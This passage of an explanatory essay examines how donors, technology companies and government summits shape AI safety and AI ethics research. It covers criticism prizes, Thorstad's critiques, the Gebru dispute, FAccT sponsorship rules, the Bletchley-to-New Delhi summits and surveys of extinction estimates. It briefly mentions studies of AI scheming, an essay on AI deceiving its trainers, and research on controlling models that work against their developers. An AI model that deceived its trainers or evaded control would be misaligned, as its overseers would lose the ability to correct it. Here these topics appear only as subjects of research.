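Ahmed and colleagues argue that these practices reinforce one another and that members spread their ideas further by working in companies, universities and policy groups. This is a convincing description of how a small group keeps its views and gains influence, but it can't show whether those views are wrong. It also can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other fields, because the team did not study a second field in the same depth. Economics, for example, also has career advisers, forecasts and prizes. Ahmed brought her own background to the subject, having worked for the AI Now Institute, which is part of the AI ethics field.

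Readers in the field said little about the paper. When somebody posted its opening on LessWrong, it drew three comments, all about its presentation or who wrote it. One reader couldn't find the main point. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* gave the fullest response. It accepts that a close-knit field risks becoming a monoculture, and proposes that researchers publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to find flaws in their own claims, so that outsiders can check work that now depends heavily on trust and reputation.

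### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Donors have also paid people to disagree with them. In 2022 a contest on the Effective Altruism Forum offered $100,000 for criticism of the movement. Alex Bates won $25,000 for work that included a review of GiveWell's calculations, and Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for questioning an Open Philanthropy forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.

The FTX Future Fund offered much larger prizes that September. It estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI were built by 2070. Anyone who moved that estimate below 7% or above 35% could win $500,000, or $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. An optimist could therefore win as much as a pessimist. FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and the fund never paid the prizes.

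Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest on similar questions. In September 2023 it gave $225,000 to six essays:

| Prize | Winner | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish | Low interest rates suggest that investors do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly out of control |
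| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is very unlikely to deceive its trainers about its goals by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparisons with past events suggest starting from fairly low odds of catastrophe |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that only imitates people probably cannot cause extinction |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Once one allows for uncertainty at each step, most possible futures carry little risk |

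The first essay relies on the fact that people who expect to die soon or become much richer have less reason to save, which should push interest rates up. Rates were low, so either investors did not expect such changes or they were badly wrong.

All six winners argued that the danger was smaller or further off. This is strong evidence that the field's main donor doesn't pay only for alarm, since these conclusions, if true, would have weakened the case for its own AI programme. But these were one-off prizes, tiny compared with the foundation's AI safety grants, which can pay salaries for years. The contests were also meant to produce better probabilities, whereas Cremer and Kemp had questioned whether anyone should rely on such numbers at all, and who should decide which risks to take. A donor can generously reward criticism of its probabilities without having a contest suited to those questions.

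### A critic on the payroll

The philosopher David Thorstad held a three-year research post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which was close to effective altruism and received large grants from Open Philanthropy. He told Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that his contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism. It did not require him to agree with longtermism. He published several papers in philosophy journals against the main arguments for prioritising existential risk.

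*High risk, low reward* contains the most surprising of these arguments. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century. On average it can then expect four more centuries, or five if people removed all the risk from this century alone. With a risk of 1% per century, the expected number would rise from 99 to 100. For any constant risk r, the expected future is (1 − r)/r centuries before the improvement and 1/r after it, a difference of exactly one. Making this century safe is therefore worth one century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than the astronomical sums in Bostrom's calculation.

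Defenders can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in 100,000 in each later century. Removing this century's risk would then add about 20,000 expected centuries. Thorstad calls the belief in such a drop the "time of perils" hypothesis and thinks there is little evidence for it. Some longtermists reply that advanced AI, if people can control it, might protect humanity from later dangers. Neither side can test its view, because the disagreement is about the distant future.

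In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that writers often overlook how many separate dangers humanity must survive to have a long future. To have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average existential risk below about one in 700,000 per century. He also objects to estimating future populations from how many people the universe could hold, when demographers project far fewer.

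Thorstad still thinks money has distorted the debate. He told Pierson and Gibert that donations and media attention had made it hard for academics to focus on the core questions of AI ethics, because universities could not compete on that scale. One of the hosts was less sure, pointing to the many philosophy jobs in AI ethics that had nothing to do with extinction. The podcast had begun with an effective altruist grant, and the hosts introduced Thorstad as one of the movement's best critics.

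His case shows that a donor-funded institute could employ a persistent opponent for years. But he had an advantage over many critics because many universities hire philosophers, and he later became a professor at Vanderbilt.

### Forums or journals

Many AI safety researchers publish first on LessWrong or as preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. Their best reason is speed, since even the fastest conferences take about three months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. A warning about a model is of little use if it appears after the company has replaced the model. Traditional review has also got worse in computer science, where some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. One scientist in the discussion of Cremer's post thought criticism on the forum was often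 more rigorous than a journal's.

The forums' weakness is that their readers are self-selected. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with ape-language experiments from 50 years ago. The earlier scientists badly wanted apes to talk and read too much into the animals' behaviour. The researchers see a similar danger in a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon. Specialists in language processing also complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how models work inside, keep rediscovering old methods because they don't engage with the established conferences.

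Outside review is more valuable when few donors fund a field. A journal editor can choose referees who have never applied to Coefficient Giving and who can write anonymously, so they have less reason to worry about a funder's opinion. A forum's most active readers are more likely to share the author's funder. Referees may still share the author's assumptions, since editors tend to choose them from the author's specialty, but neither the author nor the donor picks them.

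For most work, researchers can have both speed and review by posting a result immediately and then sending it to a journal, as scientists in other subjects do. In 2023 the computer scientist David Krueger listed reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities had given him for not doing so. Some did not know how to write such papers or said they were too busy. The reason that would worry Cremer and Kemp most was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

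## Technology company money in university AI research

Researchers who worry about offending the AI safety field's donors can work at a university, but technology companies fund university research too. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others give professors grants, hire their students and sponsor the conferences where they publish. This money is especially awkward for AI ethics researchers, who study harms that the same companies may cause.

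### Tracing grants at four universities

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) traced company money at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They listed 267 computer science professors in tenure-track research posts and searched each professor's website and CV for a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Nvidia and OpenAI. They classed them as AI ethics researchers if they had published at least one paper on ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020.

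| Professors | Company grant or award | None | Unknown | Share funded, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The widely quoted 58% for AI ethics means that 19 of the 33 professors with known funding had taken money from at least one of the companies at some point in their careers. A small award from fifteen years ago counts the same as a large current grant. If none of the 16 professors with unknown funding had taken company money, the share would be 39%, and if all had, it would be 71%. The study also covers only computer science departments, so it misses the philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who do much of the work on AI ethics.

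Of the 33 ethics researchers, 19 (58%) had company funding. If they had matched computer science as a whole, 17 would have had it. Among professors working on AI, the share was also 58%. Companies seem to have been funding AI in general, and there is no sign here that they singled out professors who wrote about its ethics. The funding could still affect what those professors write.

The study's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. In 1954 American cigarette makers answered the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer with advertisements in over 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. They set up a council that paid for a good deal of sound science. But its lawyers rejected proposals that treated nicotine as addictive, and it funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping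 pet birds.

Abdalla and Abdalla see a similar pattern in technology companies, which began paying for research on responsible AI as their reputations declined in the late 2010s. Amazon, for example, shared the cost of a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with the US National Science Foundation. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had at least one organiser with current or recent ties to the companies. The exception was a workshop about financial services that featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

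The study acknowledges limits to its analogy between technology and tobacco companies. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions. Nobody has comparable documents from the technology companies, and the study doesn't claim that these companies set out to manipulate anyone. Most people also think technology has done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarettes. And researchers who want to expose a harmful AI system may need the company's permission to examine it, so avoiding every tie could mean giving up the research.

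Abdalla and Abdalla kept the tobacco comparison partly because colleagues who read early drafts couldn't see how funding might sway research, and they thought the comparison made those readers think harder. They may well be right, but an instinctive reaction isn't evidence that funding sways research. The decisive evidence against the tobacco council was its record of rejected proposals, and technology companies don't publish such records. Yet when a group funded by its rival Oracle criticised Google's academic grants, Google defended itself with the same kind of argument, questioning the work because of who had paid for it.

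### Company funding and citations

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using a database that takes funders' names from the acknowledgements. By their count, companies funded 0.6% of papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022.

These shares understate company involvement. Authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and company researchers have no obvious reason to list their salaries as funding. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) sampled 100 papers presented in 2022 at one of the same conferences and found that 44 had at least one author who worked for a company.

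According to Gnewuch and colleagues, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or charitable funding and 2% of papers with no named funder. The citation threshold differed between the groups because the percentages come from each group's h5-index, the largest number h for which h papers from a five-year period have at least h citations each.

| Funding | Papers | h5-index | Index as share of papers | Median citations |
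|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 570 | 12% | 86 |
| Public or charitable | 25,190 | 893 | 4% | 44 |
| None named | 19,820 | 380 | 2% | 10 |

A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count, and a publicly funded one needed 893. The method also makes large groups look less successful. In an invented example, one group has 5,000 papers and another has 25,000, and in both groups 10% of papers have at least 500 citations and 4.5% have at least 1,120. The small group's index is 500, or 10% of its papers, and the large group's is about 1,120, or 4.5% of its papers. The small group therefore looks more than twice as successful, although the two are equally well cited.

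The median is a fairer test, and the median company-funded paper still has about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one. But citation counts vary widely within each group. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

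They also tested whether company-funded research is insular. They took the share of references in company-funded papers that went to other company-funded papers, then subtracted the average of that share across company-funded, publicly funded and unfunded papers. For example, if company-funded papers gave 15% of their references to company-funded work and the other two groups gave 12% each, the average would be 13% and the score would be 2 points. The actual score was also 2 points. The full title of their paper refers to the "greater insularity" of company-funded work, but on this measure it was less insular than both publicly funded and unfunded work.

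### Why companies' papers might be cited more

The higher median doesn't prove that company money caused the attention. Companies have good reason to fund teams whose papers already do well. If they do, those teams would have been cited more even without the money. Comparing teams that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it would help to settle this, but the study had no lists of applicants.

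Companies also make tools that other researchers need and cite, such as PyTorch, Meta's software for building neural networks. In Aitken and colleagues' sample, 87 of the 100 papers used an already trained model, and companies had produced nearly all of these models. Training even a modest language model could cost over a million dollars, more than most university groups could spend. Academics who build on a company's model have to cite it, whatever they think of the company. Company spending also produces this attention, but the money goes to computers, and a government that bought universities the same computers might win them some of the same citations.

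Aitken and colleagues report that companies wrote 13.3% of the papers in a large archive of language research in 2022, but more than three times that share of the works that their sampled papers relied on most. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the archive also includes papers from many minor venues. At the conference they sampled, companies wrote 44% of the papers. Aitken and colleagues also say that heavy reliance on companies does not prove that companies have captured the field.

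None of the ten conferences that Gnewuch and colleagues studied specialises in ethics or safety. Their results describe AI research in general and are weak evidence about whether company money helps or hurts criticism of companies.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

A company that funds a professor can refuse the next application, but it has more control over its own staff, whom it can stop from publishing. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper about large language models with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that such models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from internet text and produce fluent writing without understanding it. In November, managers at Google, which was building such models, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

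Gebru says Google fired her. By her account, managers would not tell her who had criticised the paper or give her a proper chance to answer. She set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them. Google replied in early December by ending her employment immediately, while she was on holiday.

Google says that it accepted Timnit Gebru's resignation and brought the date forward because of an email in which she had told colleagues that their work on diversity was pointless. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that a paper she had co-written ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Gebru's team had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks. Members of her team answered that Google often approved papers at short notice.

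In both accounts, Google told its employees to withdraw the paper or take their names off it, which is direct pressure whether or not Gebru resigned. The accounts differ on the motive. Leaked documents cited by Abdalla and Abdalla make a commercial motive more believable, since they show Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. But Google could have had a commercial motive and still been right that the paper left out relevant work.

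"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021 and became one of the best-known works in AI ethics. The Future of Life Institute cited it in the pause letter two years later. If Google wanted the paper to go unnoticed, it failed, though a less famous researcher's paper might have gone unnoticed. Google had dismissed Mitchell in February, saying she had broken its security rules, and the paper listed her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Gebru later founded her own institute with $3.7 million from foundations including MacArthur and Ford.

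### Sponsorship and the FAccT conference

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* was published at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that is one of the two main meetings in AI ethics. Google had sponsored the conference in each of its first three years. After Gebru and Mitchell left Google, the organisers suspended the company's sponsorship, saying that this was "in the best interests of the community", according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts’ exit*. Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* points out that the organisers still took money that year from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google.

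*Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) found company sponsors at 168 of 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. One computer vision conference in 2017 had more than 100 sponsors. Sponsorship of machine learning and computer vision increased greatly after 2015, while the theory of computation saw no significant growth in sponsors per conference. This suggests that companies follow subjects that are already becoming valuable at least as much as they create interest in them.

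A year after the suspension, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argued that the problem extended well beyond one sponsor. They said that companies responsible for some of the worst ethical problems in technology paid the salaries of many of FAccT's organisers and used the conference as proof of their good intentions. Their main example was a 2021 paper auditing software from Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants. Pymetrics had funded the university team and agreed the limits of the audit with them, and four of the paper's eight authors, including the chief executive, worked for the company.

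The audit team had a reasonable case for cooperating, because Pymetrics gave them source code and design details that outsiders normally can't see. But they let the company help decide which questions to ask, and readers could easily take the conference's acceptance of the paper as approval of the product. Young and colleagues point to medicine, where two studies of annual meetings found that every company-sponsored contribution favoured the sponsor. They offer no similar count for FAccT, and one badly compromised paper isn't enough to establish how common the problem is.

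Other people at FAccT shared some of their unease. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 60 authors, reviewers and organisers, and company influence was a major theme in the answers. One respondent wrote that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask" inside companies. Others hoped FAccT could find a way for good company researchers to contribute.

FAccT now has detailed sponsorship rules, set out in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023). A sponsor pays between $10,000 and $75,000 into a common fund and cannot decide how the organisers spend it. In return, it gets a logo on the website, free places at the conference and, at the higher sponsorship levels, a list of attendees who have agreed to share their details. Sponsors get no slot in the programme and no say over papers, speakers or prizes. Before approaching a sponsor, the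 organisers tell the steering committee, whose members have at least a week to object. Two objections lead to a vote, and the sponsor is accepted unless a majority votes against it.

FAccT's rules are stricter than those of many conferences. FAccT's *Sponsorship policy review* (2023) found no sponsorship policy at several others, including ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and AIES, the other main AI ethics conference. FAccT's rules make it hard to buy influence through sponsorship, but they wouldn't have prevented the Pymetrics paper, because that money went to the authors. The rules ask authors to declare relationships that might bias a reviewer, but this doesn't tell readers who paid for the research.

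Conferences with company sponsors still accepted work by the sponsors' critics. FAccT published the paper that Google had tried to stop, as well as an attack on FAccT itself by Young and colleagues. Abdalla and Abdalla presented their comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies at AIES.

### Topics that each payer leaves thin

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% dealt with training models on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers, and 24% tried to explain how models work inside. Only one involved deliberately creating a misbehaving model to study it. None dealt with dangers from several AI systems interacting, or with keeping control of a model that might be working against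 its developer.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour research that improved their products or reputations, or helped them comply with regulations, and to leave the rest to others. Donors filled part of that gap. Redwood Research, which depends on their grants, was already developing ways to control untrustworthy models. Companies have published more on deceptive models since 2024, so Delaney and colleagues' map of company research is out of date in places, but the reasoning behind it still makes sense.

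AI safety donors fund little work on a different set of subjects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* lists concerns that appear almost exclusively in ethics papers, including software that manages workers, the collection of personal data without consent, and people's inability to challenge an automated decision. Holden Karnofsky gave gradual social harms a low priority in 2016, and other foundations spend less on AI. Companies pay for some work on fairness, but a company can fix a biased formula without asking whether it should sell the product, and Abdalla and Abdalla complain that companies prefer to treat fairness as a mathematical problem.

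Donors and companies fund few experiments with people. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, who broadly agreed that such studies were valuable and named shortages of time, money and participants as the main obstacles. Money is only part of the explanation, since technical researchers also valued these methods less than others did.

### Two literatures

Judging by their papers, safety and ethics researchers also read little of each other's work. *Bridging the Gap* used a language model to check 3,555 papers and found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Most of the rest mention it only in passing. Among papers that do refer to the other field, ethics papers are about six times as likely as safety papers to reject its whole approach. The papers that engage most closely with the other field are often about whose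 values an AI system should follow, a question both fields consider their own.

The separation between AI safety and AI ethics research is real, but some measures exaggerate it. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. When they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 53%. A small core of prolific authors holds most research networks together. The share of pairs of safety and ethics authors linked by chains of five steps or fewer is better evidence of separation. It was only 16.9%, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

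Roytburg and Miller blame the divide between AI ethics and AI safety research on separate conferences, departments and funding streams, but they didn't record who funded the papers. The fields also differ in their methods and in what they consider a serious harm, which could keep them apart even with the same funders. They already have some funders in common, such as Google, which employed both Gebru's ethics team and DeepMind's safety researchers. *Bridging the Gap* has two authors, one of whom has a post at Google DeepMind.

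## Conferences and invitation lists, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The hosts of a government summit decide what to discuss and whom to invite, so a few officials can control which views everyone else hears. Academic conferences, by contrast, choose most of their speakers by reviewing papers. Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. Catastrophic risk dominated the one at Bletchley Park in England but was a minor topic at the one in New Delhi, even though AI safety donors were giving far more money by then.

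| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts' aims | Agreement on the risks of the most advanced AI | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Investment, jobs, public benefit and trust | Spreading AI's benefits, especially to poorer countries |
| Guests | 120 governments and organisations | Leaders by video, then ministers and companies in person | Over 1,000 people from about 100 countries | Hundreds of thousands of people, and officials from over 100 countries |
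| Place of catastrophic risk | Three of the four discussions of risk | The main subject of the companies' promises | Part of one theme out of five | At most part of one "pillar" out of seven |
| Signatories of the final text | 28 governments | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers) | About 60 countries | About 90 countries and organisations |
| Major powers that did not sign | None | China | United States, Britain | None |

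### Who went to Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak's government wanted other countries to agree on the dangers of "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. In its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it named two main concerns: misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to plan a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government said that bias, misinformation and job losses mattered too, but left them to bodies already working on them, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

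Britain left some subjects to other forums, which was a sensible way to avoid duplication but put countries outside those forums at a disadvantage. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Kenya and Nigeria, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. These countries could discuss loss of control with everyone else at the summit, but had no seat at most of the forums where the other subjects were to be discussed.

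The programme followed the aims. According to the UK government's published outline, delegates split into four discussions of risk on the first day. Three dealt with misuse, unexpected leaps in AI's abilities and loss of control. The fourth covered elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Delegates then discussed what developers, governments and scientists should do, and on the second day Sunak met a smaller group. In the chair's statement, the UK government reported that participants had found the three frontier risks "particularly pressing". This is unsurprising, since the hosts had chosen both the participants and the topics.

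Before the Bletchley Park summit, Matt Clifford, one of its two organisers, said there would be about 100 attendees and "very tough choices about invitations", DIGIT reported. The UK government's published list has 27 foreign governments, seven international bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and 46 universities, institutes and charities. Half of the companies and industry groups had headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

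Six of the 46 were clearly AI safety organisations, among them the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy, which had given money to several of them, also attended. But the guest list was more balanced than the programme, because the government also invited the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which all work mainly on present harms.

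### The complaint from those left out

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak that "the communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The signatories included Amnesty International and trade union federations with tens of millions of members. They wanted the summit to make time for people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by lenders based on their postcode. They also objected that the companies building frontier AI were helping to write the rules for it.

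The government invited two of the signatories, Mozilla and AI Now, so it had not shut out all its critics. The unions had a stronger case, because the guest list includes techUK, which represents technology companies, but no unions. Since the government expects AI to change millions of jobs, it could have invited at least one union to represent the people who do them.

The UK government answered that it had listened to people at other events. It counted 24 before the summit, where hundreds of people raised deepfakes, discrimination, the loss of creative jobs and other issues. It had promised that the four official events would feed into its planning, but two of them took place on 17 and 25 October, after it had published the programme on 16 October. Guests at those two could still influence what ministers said, but could hardly change the summit's topics.

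Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, defended the narrow focus by saying that nobody had done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* replied that many well-funded organisations did this, often with ties to technology companies. Donelan was right if she meant governments, which had barely started. But donors had been paying nonprofits to do it for years, and the British government was about to use those nonprofits.

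### How safety researchers reached the organisers

In June 2023 the department responsible for AI employed one researcher with experience of frontier models. Its new unit for testing such models, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had to recruit more before November. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced hires from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Christiano and Yoshua Bengio joined its advisory board, alongside the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and a family doctor. The taskforce's partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which was part of Christiano's centre and later became METR.

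Open Philanthropy funded much of this expertise. Besides its grant to the Center for AI Safety, it gave Christiano's centre $1.25 million over two years. Another guest at Bletchley, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a London think tank that advises officials on extreme risks and helps to place experts in government. By June 2022 it had received over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Open Philanthropy's £4 million grant to the think tank, described in *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, came after the summit, so it cannot explain the invitation.

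Byline Times (2023) saw a conflict of interest in these ties. Christiano had earlier advised Holden Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, and by 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's centre. Christiano also advised the Taskforce, and his centre was one of its partners. The newspaper asked the department whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, his former employer, and got no reply. The Taskforce had said its appointments would follow the department's usual rules on conflicts, but outsiders could not check how it applied them.

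None of this shows that a donor asked the government for anything. Officials needed people who could test a model for dangerous abilities within weeks, and most of those people worked for AI companies or grant-funded nonprofits. ARC Evals had already examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic. If officials had relied on company staff alone, the companies would have been "marking their own homework", as the Taskforce put it. The grants mattered because they had created a supply of independent testers. Those testers also tended to take catastrophe seriously, so even a government choosing purely on skill would have adopted some of their outlook.

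Sunak had other sources for that outlook, including his May 2023 meeting with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, which *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes. The heads of the leading laboratories did not need a foundation's grant to get a meeting at Downing Street. A summit on AI safety might well have happened without the donor-funded groups, although its organisers would probably have known less about testing models.

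### New hosts, new agendas

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, which added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) recounts that sixteen companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Ministers from 27 countries agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone to make a chemical weapon. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement.

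Emmanuel Macron wanted the Paris summit to attract investment, and announced €109 billion. Safety was placed under the theme of trust, alongside themes on work, culture, public-interest AI and global governance. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the final statement, though China signed. Britain objected that the text was too vague about governance and did not deal properly with national security. Amodei called Paris a missed opportunity because he thought it had neglected the most serious risks. The unions and human rights groups had also called Bletchley a missed opportunity, but because they thought it had focused too much on such risks.

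By then Britain had a new government. According to the New Statesman (2026), Hassabis was the guest at a cabinet meeting in November 2024 where Keir Starmer's ministers, worn down by budget cuts, agreed on their commitment to AI. Hassabis had earlier briefed Sunak on existential risk, but Starmer's ministers were looking for growth. Days after the Paris summit, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

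India went further in the same direction. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as a decisive shift from hazards to spreading AI's benefits. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists the declaration's seven pillars, which include skills, wider access to AI, scientific discovery and economic growth. Only the pillar on trustworthy systems is close to Bletchley's subject. Even there the signatories called secure AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). On that view, safety matters largely because people will not use technology they distrust, which is a reasonable argument but has little to do with extinction.

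The United States, China, Britain and the EU all endorsed the New Delhi text. It had 88 signatories when the summit closed, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the number at 91. The text contains no concrete commitments, so the signatories gave up very little by endorsing it.

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The two Swiss priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda.

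Donor funding for AI safety grew throughout the same period. Coefficient Giving's commitments roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and for 2026 it expects about $1 billion from Good Ventures alone, plus more from dozens of other funders it advises, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. That is more than a hundred times the cost of the Geneva summit. Yet catastrophic risk was probably less prominent in New Delhi than at any earlier summit, which suggests that such money could not set a summit's agenda.

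Investment fits the change better. Macron had €109 billion to announce, and Fortune's headline on New Delhi was about a "$200 billion boost" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). A host hoping for sums like these has little reason to spend two days on how AI might kill people. Donors may still have slowed the decline, and some of Bletchley's results have lasted without depending on donors. Governments there commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chairs, and the British institute has kept growing on public money.

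### A survey of invited guests

The AI safety field also holds its own meetings, many of which are not open to the public. One is the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked guests to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. None of them answered below 5%, and nine answered 70% or more.

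One guest explained that they put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future worthless. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. A headline that reported the 25% as the chance of everyone dying would therefore be wrong.

The best broad comparison is the survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues.

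| | Summit guests | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | Autumn 2023 |
| Respondents | 59 invited guests who agreed to publication | 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those asked |
| Outcome | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI |
| Median probability | 25% | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
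| Median date for an even chance of human-level AI | 2033 | 2047 |

The questions differ in ways that could widen the gap. The guests could count nuclear war and engineered pandemics, while the researchers were asked about AI. Human-level AI was also defined for the guests as machines able to do over 90% of 2025's jobs, and for the researchers as machines better and cheaper than people at every task. When Grace and colleagues asked about whole occupations instead of tasks, the median date was 2116 instead of 2047, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing.

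Wording also affected the risk estimates. Researchers asked about AI causing human extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5%. Others, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%, although the second event is part of the first and so cannot be more likely. These are rough impressions, and a difference of a few percentage points means little, but the gap between 5% and 25% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

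The surveys are also more than two years apart, and AI improved a great deal in between. That probably explains much of the difference in predicted dates. Between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. But the median risk stayed at 5%, so timing is a weaker explanation for the guests' higher estimates of danger.

### Selected, better informed, or both?

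Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. In an invented example, 1,000 researchers each hold one of four estimates of the risk, and those with higher estimates are more likely to make a career of working on it.

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Share who join the field | People in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 1 in 100 | 4 |
| 5% | 300 | 1 in 50 | 6 |
| 25% | 200 | 1 in 10 | 20 |
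| 50% | 100 | 1 in 5 | 20 |

The median risk estimate is 5% among all 1,000 people and 25% among the 50 who join the field, though nobody in the example learned anything or changed their mind. Most of the selection happens before an organiser invites anyone, because someone who puts the risk at 1% has usually chosen another job. An organiser who picked names from the field at random would still get a worried group of attendees.

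The summit's guests know things that most AI researchers don't. Many of them test models for dangerous behaviour or study how control of AI might fail, while a typical conference author may work on medical images. Their view on AI timelines has held up well, since other researchers have been moving towards it.

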